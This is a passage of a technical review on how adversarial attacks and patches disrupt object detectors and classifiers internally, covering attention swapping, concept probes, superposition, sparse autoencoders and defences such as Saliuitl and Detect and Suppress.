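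The third premise is plausible but is supported by only a few attention maps. Researchers could test it on all 5,000 COCO validation images by measuring how much the attention from each object's tokens changes under PGD or AFOG, and checking whether the change is larger for objects the detector then misses.

Premise 4 doesn't follow from the other three. Even if an attacker can hide objects by corrupting attention, an ordinary attack may hide them in another way and disturb attention only as a side effect.

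There is some reason to think so, because the gradient steers ordinary attacks towards the values. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in DETR's last encoder layer, where Nazeri and Yahn observed the changes in attention, the gradient through the attention weights was about nine times smaller than the gradient through the values. However, they measured this on a single natural image, and the ratio could change as an attack proceeds.

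Comparisons between detectors give mixed evidence. Nazeri and colleagues used PGD to compute perturbations on DETR, then tested them on other models. Faster R-CNN lost 55% as many points as DETR did, and that damage can't depend on encoder attention because Faster R-CNN has none. DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone lost 106% as many, so the DETR models share a further weakness, which could be attention or something else in their design.

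*On the Importance of Backbone* also compares DN-DETR with two convolutional detectors after training all three to resist attacks. All three had the same type of backbone, pretrained on attacked images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, DN-DETR scored 27.7 under attack, Faster R-CNN 25.5 and FCOS 25.2. Encoder attention evidently didn't make DN-DETR easier to attack than the other two, although the training may have made its attention more robust along with the rest of the model.

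Corrupted attention can harm detection by itself, as it did when Hütten and colleagues zeroed attention weights on unattacked images. Carion and colleagues trained a version of DETR without an encoder, and it lost only a few points of average precision. But a detector trained with encoder attention may come to depend on it, and an attack could exploit that dependence.

### Separating attention weights from values

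*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) explains that a head's attention weights and values can be studied separately. A researcher can therefore take one from the clean run and the other from the attacked run.

Suppose a token on a dog attends to two tokens, one on the dog and one on the background, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their values contribute 2 and 0 units of evidence for "dog", so the token receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. Attack A changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 and the values to 0.4 and 0. Attack B changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 and the values to 1.8 and 0.

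| Evidence for "dog" | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked weights, attacked values | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Clean weights, attacked values | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Attacked weights, clean values | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Both attacks visibly disrupt attention and remove about 90% of the evidence. Swapping in clean attention weights restores 89% of the lost evidence under attack B but only 10% under attack A, which suggests that disrupted attention is the main problem only under attack B. An attention map alone wouldn't show this difference. Under attack A, swapping in clean values restores 50% of the lost evidence. This and the 10% from clean weights don't add up to 100% because the head multiplies weights by values, so each kind of damage makes the other worse.

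No published study appears to have made this swap in an attacked object detector. Lovisotto and colleagues restored only whole tokens, and Jayasundara and colleagues left how corrupted attention propagates to the predictions for future work.

In DETR, the test would need two runs. In the first, the detector processes the attacked image, but the researcher replaces the attention maps in all six encoder layers with those from the clean run. In the second, the detector processes the clean image with the attention maps from the attacked run. There are four possible results for an object that the attack hides:

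| Attacked image, clean attention | Clean image, attacked attention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Missed | The attack works through attention |
| Missed | Detected | The attack works through the features |
| Missed | Missed | Either kind of damage is enough |
| Detected | Detected | The attack needs both kinds of damage |

In the second run, the values after the first layer are no longer entirely clean, because the corrupted attention has already mixed the tokens. The researcher can accept this and measure the full effect of corrupted attention, or hold every layer's values at their clean state and measure only the direct effect.

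Two controls would guard against misleading results. Using attention maps from an image with random noise should leave the clean detections intact. Attention maps and features from different runs may not be compatible, so using maps from an unrelated photograph would show how much any mismatched attention harms detection.

The researcher should run the test on PGD and AFOG as well as on the attack that targets attention. If clean attention maps don't restore detections even under the attention attack, the second premise is wrong. If they restore detections under that attack but not under PGD or AFOG, the second premise is right and the fourth is wrong. The researcher should also count missed objects separately from other errors, since AFOG causes both.

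DINO would need a third component in the swap, because its attention depends on the positions of the sampling points as well as their weights. Positions, weights and values could each be clean or attacked, giving eight combinations. Testing these would show whether dispersion makes DINO miss objects by evening out the weights or by moving the sampling points off the object.

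## Probes, concepts and overlapping features

Replacing activations can show where an attack disrupts a network, but not whether it erased evidence for a dog, added evidence for a cat, or changed something that has no everyday name. To find out, researchers look for directions in a layer's activations that correspond to properties of the image. Nearly all work that applies this idea to attacks uses image classifiers rather than object detectors.

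### Reading a concept from activations

To find a direction for "dog", a researcher collects a layer's activations at positions that show a dog and at positions that don't, then trains a linear classifier to separate them. In the notation of *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), this gives a concept vector v_c and a threshold t_c, and the probe reports the concept when

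v_c · h > t_c,

where h is the activation vector. The dot product is the concept's readout. With v_c = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1, the activation (1, 1) has a readout of 1.4 and counts as a dog. If an attack moves it to (1, 0.4), the readout falls to 0.92 and the probe no longer reports one.

The activations of object detectors also contain directions that correspond to concepts. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) locates human body parts in the activations of Mask R-CNN. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) compares concepts across YOLOv5, SSD and an R-CNN model, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) measures how well concepts separate in YOLOv5 and DETR. None of these studies aimed to explain adversarial attacks.

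High accuracy on the training images is weak evidence that a layer represents a concept, because a linear classifier on 512 channels can almost always separate 200 training examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new images. The researcher also has to compare it with a probe on an untrained copy of the network, since even random filters preserve some information about colour and texture. If most of the dogs in the images are on grass, the probe may have learned to detect grass instead of dogs. *Revealing Similar Semantics* reduces this risk by pasting small pieces of people onto random noise, though the resulting images look nothing like photographs.

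Attacks call for one more control. A probe trained on clean images may fail on attacked ones because the dog information has gone, or because it has moved to a different direction. Training a second probe on attacked images, with the true labels, would distinguish the two. If the second probe can still find the dogs, the attack has left the information in the layer but out of the first probe's reach. (A probe can also learn to recognize attacked images in general, which makes it a possible alarm.)

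Even a well-controlled probe may detect a property that the rest of the network doesn't use, as in Huang and Chang's counting model. This can happen when the network uses a different direction from the probe. Suppose the dog score is 3h₁ + h₂ and the concept vector for "grass" is (−1, 3). Moving the activation along that vector changes the score by 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the score doesn't depend on grass even though the probe can detect it. TCAV checks for this by measuring how quickly an output changes as the activation moves along the concept vector. A result above zero is still ambiguous, because a vector trained on dogs in parks may point partly towards "dog" and partly towards "grass", and the output may depend on only one of them.

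### Part detectors that respond to the wrong images

Some individual units in a classifier seem to detect parts of objects. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested whether these units still do so under attack. They made 500,000 attacked images by perturbing each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs towards ten wrong labels, and optimized each perturbation against AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. For each unit, they looked at the 1% of images that activated it most.

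On ordinary photographs, one unit near the end of VGG-16's convolutional layers responds to birds' heads. On attacked images, it responds to many kinds of objects, most of which the network has misclassified as birds, and it doesn't respond to real birds that the attack has caused the network to misclassify. Across the three networks, the more specific a unit's preferred classes were, the more its response followed the attacker's label instead of the image's content.

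The whole layer changed in the same way. In ResNet-18, an attacked image's features were on average 1.34 times as far from real images of its true class as those images were from each other. The attacked image's features were 0.76 times as far from the target class as the true class usually is.

Dong and colleagues conclude that these units never truly detected objects or parts. Another possibility is that the unit detects birds' heads well on the kind of images it was trained for but is still easy to trigger artificially. The network's final layers get all their information from this layer, so an attack that produces the label "bird" has to make the layer's activations resemble those for a bird photograph in some respect. In practice, a unit's name based on clean images can't be trusted on attacked ones. If the "bird head" unit is active in an attacked run, a researcher shouldn't assume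 that anything in the picture looks like a bird's head.

### How an attack changes a classifier's concepts

A concept need not correspond to a single unit. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts represented as directions across many channels. They tested five convolutional classifiers: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana, and attacked each photograph towards each of the other seven labels using C&W and two closely related methods, BIM and PGD. A fourth attack pasted a ready-made "banana" patch onto the images.

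They first compared clean and attacked activations at four depths, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Similarity fell faster and faster with depth. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, it was close to 0.2 under BIM and PGD. C&W, whose perturbations are smaller, reduced similarity less, and the patch ended at about the same level as C&W.

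They then examined the concepts in only one deep layer of each network, so the study can't show how the mix of concepts changes from layer to layer. To find the concepts, they factorized the activations A into A ≈ WM, where each row of M is a direction and W holds the amount of each direction at each position, with no negative numbers allowed. When BIM turned fire trucks into taxis in ResNet-18, a direction for "windshield" still had a counterpart among the clean directions but highlighted different parts of the image. Another direction had no clean counterpart and no obvious meaning. The direction for the bottom of the cab fell from first to third in importance. C&W usually kept the same concepts but changed their weights and ranking.

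Mikriukov and colleagues also asked whether the perturbation, measured as the attacked activation minus the clean one, consists of a few directions. They counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variation, were needed to account for a given share of its variance. Converted from percentages, their results for two of the networks are roughly:

| Network | Attack | Channels | Directions for 50% of variance | Directions for 90% of variance |
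|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BIM | 512 | 60 | 300 |
| ResNet-18 | Patch | 512 | 6 | 160 |
| ResNet-50 | BIM | 2,048 | 50 | 490 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 2,048 | 6 | 160 |

The paper describes the perturbation as built from a few meaningful directions. This is fair for the patch, where a few directions account for half of the variance, although similar changes were to be expected because every image carried a similar patch. The description fits BIM poorly, since the number of directions there is 300 out of 512. The share of variance also doesn't measure importance, because a small change in the right direction can flip a label while a large change in another direction has no effect.

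A more convincing test intervened on the activations directly. It extracted three directions from the positive part of the perturbations, then moved clean activations along one direction at a time, by as much as the attack had. One or two of the three usually raised the target label's confidence and lowered the original's, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. So a single direction can reproduce part of the attack. Removing that direction from the attacked run would show whether the attack depends on it, but this was not tested.

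The directions were similar for different attacks and different starting classes when the target label was the same. With "taxi" as the target in ResNet-50, directions from attacks on vehicles, animals and fruit formed two large clusters. This similarity may be due more to the classifier than to the attacks. In the last block of ResNet-50, the taxi score is a weighted sum of the averaged features, so every successful attack has to change those features in a way that raises the sum. Rathi and Yu, however, found that the most important channel varied a lot between photographs with the same target. Both findings can be true if the shared direction is spread over many channels.

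### Features that share dimensions

Many researchers think that networks represent far more features than a layer has dimensions. They can do this only by giving features directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature j as

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

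where a_j is how active the feature is, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any one image. An attacker can try to make it large.

Take a layer with two dimensions and five features, whose directions are 72 degrees apart. "Person" points to 0 degrees, and the others to 72, 144, 216 and 288. On a clean photograph only "person" is active, at 1, so its readout is 1. The attacker leaves it alone and activates the features at 144 and 216 degrees at 0.6 each. The cosine of both angles is −0.809, so the readout for "person" becomes

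1 + 2 × 0.6 × (−0.809) = 0.03.

The "person" readout has fallen almost to zero, even though the network fully detected the evidence for a person. If the five features had mutually perpendicular directions, the same change would have left the readout at 1. The overlap can also produce a false "person" readout. With "person" inactive, activating the features at 72 and 288 degrees at 0.6 each gives a readout of 2 × 0.6 × 0.309 = 0.37.

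After the first attack, the layer's activation is (0.03, 0), and all five readouts are close to zero. Nothing in this layer distinguishes a person whose signal has been cancelled from an empty scene. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at an earlier layer, before the features were squeezed together.

Changes of 0.6 are large, but each change can be small if more features are changed. If 100 features each overlap with "person" by −0.1, activating each at 0.1 lowers the readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial perturbations look like noise because they slightly change many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Networks can learn thresholds that suppress ordinary interference between features, but an attacker can add enough interference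 to exceed those thresholds.

### Tests of interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the vulnerability of tiny networks to adversarial attacks closely follows the number of features they store per dimension, but does not confidently extend this result to real networks. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They also found that training the networks to resist attacks reduced the number of features per dimension and made the networks more robust than this reduction would predict. The arrangement of the features may matter as well as their number.

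Stevinson and colleagues built a toy classifier that adds up the evidence for each of k classes after compressing it into m numbers. For a linear network, the most efficient way to raise class k's score over class j's is to change the input in proportion to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_k and w_j are the weights that read out the two classes. PGD found almost exactly this perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This sounds like strong support for the theory but isn't, because the formula is simply the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows the gradient. The match would be just as close in a network with no overlap.

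The experiments that varied the overlap are better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, counting only attacks that left the true answer unchanged. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of features. The transfer rate was 5% when the training data left the arrangement free and 98% when correlations in the data forced all networks into nearly the same arrangement. In this setting, overlap is enough to create the weakness and to explain why different networks share it.

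They next trained vision transformers on small photographs and inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". For each attack, they measured how well the overlaps between the class weights predicted the score changes for classes other than the original and target. The table gives this correlation for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the accuracy before and after an attack bounded at 2/255.

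| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The correlation is highest when the classes overlap most, as predicted. Some of this is because the activation has only two dimensions, so an attack that moves it towards "car" will almost always move it towards or away from the other classes too.

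The last column is a problem for the theory. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten should have removed most of the overlap between classes and, going by the toy networks, most of the vulnerability, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two points. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. That is reasonable, but the figures also suggest that overlap between class weights isn't what made these transformers easy to attack. Features may still overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment didn't vary. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

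Nobody can yet control superposition throughout a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly, using the error of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that reconstructs activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. They expected more overlap between features to cause more error, and the error was lower for ResNet-18 models trained to resist attacks. They saw no explanation other than less overlap, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, some of which could make its activations easier to reconstruct without reducing overlap.

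### Fragile patterns in the data

A rival account explains adversarial attacks by patterns in photographs that people can't see but that do predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because they are useful, and attackers exploit them because tiny changes can reverse them. Gorton and Lewis describe the best-known evidence, a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas's team altered images so that a network gave them a wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained something that helps to recognize real cats.

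Both accounts can explain this result. Gorton and Lewis argue that the perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, and that a new network can learn from this mixture. Both accounts also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns and feature overlaps.

The two accounts differ on what would make a network robust. If fragile patterns are the cause, a network with room for every feature should still be vulnerable, because the patterns remain useful, whereas if overlap is the cause, the extra room should help. The transformer results fit the fragile-pattern account better, at least for the final layer. The toy classifier supports the overlap account, because its data contain no fragile patterns. Every input is reliable evidence for its class, but the network is still easy to fool when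 it has to compress the inputs. This evidence is too weak to support even a guess about real networks, but it gives no reason to think that they have only one of the two weaknesses.

When an attack makes the detector miss a dog, the accounts predict different activity inside the network. A fragile pattern for "cat" should activate features that also respond to real cats, while interference could lower the dog's readout through features unrelated to cats or dogs. Checking this requires a way to list the features that the attack activates.

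### Sparse autoencoders and what they can name

A sparse autoencoder could provide such a list. In a common version, described in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), it computes

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b)) and ĥ = W_d z + b′,

where z has many more entries than h. Training rewards it for making ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction.

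To study an attack, a researcher would compute z in the clean and attacked runs and find the entries that changed most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses to test by intervention. Here, the researcher would reset a few of them to their clean values and check whether the prediction recovers. Because the reconstruction ĥ is never exact, it is safer to keep the attacked activation and add only the change due to the chosen features.

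The features seem to carry attacks. In a preliminary test on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers tested, accuracy on successfully attacked images rose from 0% to only 1% or 2%, so whatever fooled the model was still present in the reconstruction. In the last layer it rose to 11%, but the reconstruction also lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 percentage points.

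Images attacked with PGD also activate more features. In the last stage of ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active features on clean images and 351 under PGD. A simpler one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The rise under PGD is consistent with the idea that attacks combine many small interferences. It would also occur if an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations used more features to represent unusual ones. The comparison doesn't include random noise.

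Interference may be the hardest kind of attack to describe with a sparse autoencoder. In the five-feature example, the attacked activation is (0.03, 0). An autoencoder trained to use few active features would represent this as a very weakly active person feature, although three features are strongly active. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the features wouldn't cancel so completely, but the training for sparsity would still make it harder to find an attack that uses many features.

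Tests in 2026, all on ordinary or edited images, gave further reasons for caution. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to human labels for birds and for COCO objects. Even small groups of features matched the labels less well than linear probes did. The researchers then erased one type of object from COCO photographs and checked whether its features switched off. Larger sets of features matched the labels better, but past a certain size they usually responded less well to the erasure. Some popular measures of interpretability did not distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one.

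Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders that reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in image features. They had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches and then predict where it would be active. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Poor captions could partly explain the low correlations, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that people can name.

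Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. This fails when several properties occur together, such as the presence of stripes and their spacing. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) turned a feature up and down and decoded the result into an image to show what had changed. A language model then picked which of two new photographs activated the feature more, a task on which guessing would score 50%. For one model's features on a set of bird photographs, the most activating images alone gave 66.3%, and adding the decoded images raised this to 68.2%. Adding images that barely activated the feature instead gave 73.0%, and using all three kinds gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, the decoded images lowered the score for the same model. A name is therefore a rough guide at best, and an attack may push a feature into a range where the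 name no longer applies, as with the bird-head unit.

### From class labels to boxes and objectness

No published study seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a detector such as YOLO or DETR, using either clean or attacked images. The findings about attacked concepts, units and overlapping features all come from classifiers or toy networks.

The pressure on features to overlap may be different in a detector than in a classifier. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an ImageNet version of ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be perpendicular. Faster R-CNN's proposal network also uses 512 numbers at each position, but it computes only nine objectness scores and 36 box offsets from them, so these 45 outputs could have perpendicular directions. Objectness has to respond to every kind of object, so it depends on many features, such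 as fur, wheels and outlines. For interference to hide an object at this stage, the overlap would have to be among those features.

Unlike classifiers, object detectors predict box offsets. A network can use a threshold to ignore slight interference in a class score, but every error in an offset moves the box. Probes for offsets would have to predict a number instead of a yes or no.

Many of the classifier results describe one vector for the whole image, while a detector makes a separate prediction for each location or query. A direction for "dog" therefore has to work at the position that produces the dog's box. Because deep receptive fields are wide, the direction may partly reflect the neighbouring grass there.

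A first test could use YOLO and an attack that makes dogs disappear. The researcher would train a "dog" probe on clean activations from the layer before the predictions, scale its vector v to length 1, and correct the attacked activation along that direction only:

h_new = h_attacked + (v · h_clean − v · h_attacked) v.

If this correction raises the dog's class score but not its objectness, the attack must also have damaged something the "dog" direction doesn't capture. If the box returns, the researcher should try changes of the same size in random directions and in the directions for other concepts, to check that the effect is specific to the "dog" direction.

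## Whether internal evidence helps to detect and repair attacks

A researcher needs the clean image to replace attacked activations with clean ones. A detector in use has only the attacked image, so in practice both detecting the attack and choosing what to change must rely on that image alone. Such a repair also tests the explanation it is based on. If a patch hides people by producing oversized activations, shrinking those activations should bring the people back, and an attacker who has to avoid producing them should do less damage.

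Most defences against patches look for the patch and paint over it. The detector will then usually find the person again, whether the patch had captured attention, produced large feature vectors or worked in some way nobody has thought of. This success therefore shows that the defence found the patch, but not how the patch worked.

An adaptive attack, which the attacker optimizes with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test for a defence that relies on an internal signal. If the attacker can make equally harmful patches without the signal, the signal was a by-product. If every patch without the signal is weak, the attack probably depends on it. But patches can also be weak because the attacker searched badly, which is common when part of the defence has no usable gradient.

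### Painting over the pixels that Grad-CAM marks

Liang, Li and Huang (2021) proposed an early defence of this kind in *We Can Always Catch You*. They studied a patch that hides people from YOLO by lowering its objectness score, and drew Grad-CAM maps for the "person" class score. The patch contained most of the brightest points on these maps, as if it were strong evidence for a person, although they had expected it to count as evidence against one.

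One filter paints the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores grey and runs YOLO again. In a test on 50 clean and 50 patched photographs, YOLO alone found the person in all the clean images but none of the patched ones. With the filter, it found the person in all the clean images and 46 of the patched ones. The filter takes about 85 milliseconds per image. In one example, the person stayed hidden when the filter painted under 10% of the pixels, which left too much of the patch, or over 30%, which removed too much of the person.

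Liang and colleagues suggest that the patch creates phantom people in front of the real one, which confuses the detector. The filter can't test this idea because it paints over the patch in grey, which removes all of the patch's effects at once. A simpler explanation is that the attack targets only objectness, which YOLO multiplies by the class score to get its confidence. If objectness falls from 0.9 to 0.05 while the "person" score rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the confidence still falls from 0.72 to about 0.05. For half of the patch's pixels, the change that lowers objectness also raises the Grad-CAM score, compared with 8% of ordinary pixels. The patch's brightness in the Grad-CAM map may therefore be a side effect of an attack that did not constrain the class score.

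Liang and colleagues then attacked their own filter. They adjusted the patches to lower the Grad-CAM scores by about 70% in total while keeping objectness low, and 28 of the 50 adjusted patches hid the person from YOLO despite the filter. They concede that the signature is specific to the attack. We learn more about the mechanism from this failure than from the filter's success, because it shows that a patch can hide a person without standing out on the "person" map.

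Their second defence runs YOLO on a small region of the image, enlarges the region step by step, and raises an alarm if a person found in a smaller region disappears from a larger one. It caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, with no false alarms on 100 clean images, but takes about 1.5 seconds per image. It doesn't use saliency or require an account of what the patch does inside the network. It relies only on the rest of the person still being recognizable. However, the adjusted patches were designed to evade the Grad-CAM filter, so this was not an adaptive test of the second defence.

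### Early feature maps in Saliuitl

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *Saliuitl*, used feature maps to decide whether an image contains a patch and where it is. They summed YOLOv2's activations after its first pooling layer across all channels, which gave a map with one number per position. They then marked the positions above each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the map's highest value.

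At each threshold, the method records four attributes: the number of marked positions, the number of clusters they form, the average distance between positions within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. In an ordinary street scene, the marked positions might thin out gradually as the threshold rises, while an adversarial patch might leave a compact cluster that remains even at the highest thresholds. A small neural network uses all 80 numbers to classify the image as attacked or not.

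After an alarm, the repair starts at the highest threshold. It fills in the pixels behind the marked clusters from their surroundings, runs YOLOv2 again, and adds any newly found objects to the output. It repeats these steps at each lower threshold, filling in a larger area each time, and stops before the filled area covers half the image.

On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, a patch covering a fifth of one person's box made YOLOv2 lose an object in 66 of 288 images. Saliuitl recovered the detections in 39 of the 66, while three defences that look for patches in the image itself recovered 20 or 21. Object Seeker, which splits the image along many lines and pools the detections from the parts, recovered 43. It also reported many duplicate and nonexistent objects, so it kept only 60% of the clean mAP, compared with 69% for Saliuitl. These figures somewhat overstate each method's performance,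 because Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose the best settings for each method in each scenario.

According to the supplement to *Saliuitl*, the alarm network was trained on only 123 INRIA photographs, with a different patch from the one in the test. The pattern in the early activations is therefore not unique to a single patch. But because these activations come from layers close to the input, they may mostly reflect contrast and texture, so a busy but harmless poster might also set off the alarm. They are also little help in explaining how the detection fails later in the network.

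The adaptive test provides better evidence. Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimized patches both to hide people and to avoid the alarm, using seven different weights for avoiding it. The patches got past the alarm more often but became much less effective at hiding people, as one would expect if hiding a person from YOLOv2 requires strong, compact activations early in the network.

Part of the drop could arise because the attacker lacks a useful gradient. The four attributes depend on which positions exceed a threshold, so a slight change to a pixel usually leaves them exactly the same, and the ordinary gradient is zero. An attacker has to use an approximate gradient instead, and a better approximation might find patches that avoid being flagged and still do harm. The test also covered only single patches on one dataset.

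### Suppressing a feature in a robot-control model

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model's activations instead of filling in pixels in the input. It studies robot-control models, not object detectors. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, and they succeed if the robot completes a simulated task. The work is still useful here because it uses a probe and a sparse autoencoder to defend against patches.

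They trained the autoencoder on activations from clean runs, then switched a patch on and off during ten further runs and looked for the feature whose activity followed the patch most consistently. They also trained a probe to recognize when a patch is visible. The defence changes each token's activation h to

h_new = h − g λ z d,

where z is the feature's activity, d is its direction, and λ sets the strength. The gate g is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the feature's contribution would disappear completely. The best values were only 0.2 to 0.3.

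The table shows success rates for π0.5, the stronger of the two models, each measured over 500 attempts. A single patch appears in 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames, so the number counts intervals rather than patches.

| Patch | Intervals | No defence (%) | Suppression when the probe detects a patch (%) | Constant suppression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Optimized | 3 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 |
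| Optimized | 10 | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| Picture of a gripper | 3 | 30.4 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Picture of a gripper | 10 | 4.4 | 33.6 | 0.0 |

The defence's most impressive result was against a plain picture of a robot gripper that nobody had optimized to cause errors. It raised the success rate from 4.4% to 33.6%, restoring 58% of the loss. Against the optimized patch, it restored 23% of the loss with ten intervals. With three intervals, the gain of 2.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance, since each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points. On the second model, SmolVLA, the defence raised the success rate by 1.0 and 1.4 points under attack but lowered it by 4.8 points on clean runs.

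Horiba and colleagues included a control that many studies lack. They suppressed randomly chosen features in the same way and compared the results with ten intervals of the optimized patch. Suppressing some random features helped a little and suppressing others did harm, but suppressing the selected feature helped most. The selected feature therefore seems to have some specific connection with the damage.

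Other results show that the feature is only loosely connected to the damage the patch does. Constant suppression lowered the robot's success rate on clean runs from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the feature carries information that the robot needs. When the optimized patch stayed visible throughout, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. If the patch did most of its damage through this feature, suppression should have helped in this case too. When the patch is intermittent, the robot may recover between appearances, and a small correction while the patch is visible may be enough to save the attempt.

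The probe is also less specific to adversarial patches than its accuracy suggests. It caught 82% to 85% of frames with the optimized patch and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. But in a separate test it flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, and only 2% to 6% of those with a black or white patch. It may have learned to recognize noisy texture, in which case it could flag harmless objects that have this texture and miss adversarial patches that don't. Horiba and colleagues didn't test patches optimized to evade the probe.

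A repair is more convincing when it blocks a path that the attack is known to take through the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this for typographic attacks on CLIP, in which someone misleads the model by adding a written word to the picture. Probes show that information about the word appears abruptly in the second half of the network, and that attention heads add it. The defence switches off a chosen set of these heads, which Horiba and colleagues describe as improving robustness without retraining. These heads are known to pass the word on, whereas a feature that merely correlates with an adversarial patch could be anywhere on the path from the patch to the output, or not on it at all.

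### Finding the patch and finding the person

Each of these studies used its own patches and settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested 11 defences in a common framework, using patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors, with 94 kinds of patch and 94,000 images in total. Most of the patches hide people from the detectors.

Patches meant to hide people lowered average precision for people to 30.7, averaged over the detectors. Three defences raised it to about 76. NutNet masks image regions that a network trained on clean images can't reconstruct, PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and NAPGuard is itself a detector trained to find patches. None of them needs the internal activations of the detector it protects.

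Zmask uses internal evidence by detecting unusually strong activations inside the network and masking the pixels responsible. It raised precision to only 56.7, the second-lowest result among the nine defences in the main comparison, and it reached 30.7 on Deformable DETR. So internal evidence gave no advantage against patches that were not designed to evade the defence.

Zmask did relatively well under adaptive attack, whereas several defences with better scores were easier to bypass. Zheng and colleagues explain that a patch loses much of its power when the attacker has to avoid over-activation. They say the same happens when the attacker has to avoid Jedi, which looks for image regions with unusually high entropy, meaning a lot of irregular detail. LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, was easier to bypass because an attacker can make a patch smoother without weakening it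 much.

PAD also held up, but for a different reason. It relies on a large segmentation model through which Zheng and colleagues couldn't trace gradients, so they instead forced the patch to resemble its surroundings, according to their supplement. When a defence survives because gradients are unavailable, we learn nothing about what the patch needs in order to work. Even for Zmask the evidence is limited, because Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attack from the original Zmask paper, and a stronger one might be possible.

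The comparison also shows that the defence that locates patches most accurately doesn't necessarily stop the most attacks. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Larger patches were easier to locate, yet the defences were less effective against them, perhaps because removing a large patch leaves less of the person to detect. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes masked the people themselves.

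Zheng and colleagues conclude that the average precision of the attacked object reflects the quality of a defence better than patch-detection accuracy does. This conclusion is sensible but not very surprising, because they judge quality by how often attacks still succeed, and an attack succeeds when the detector misses the object. A probe that detects 99% of patches may still be useless for repair, so researchers working on internal evidence should report what happens to the person's bounding box.

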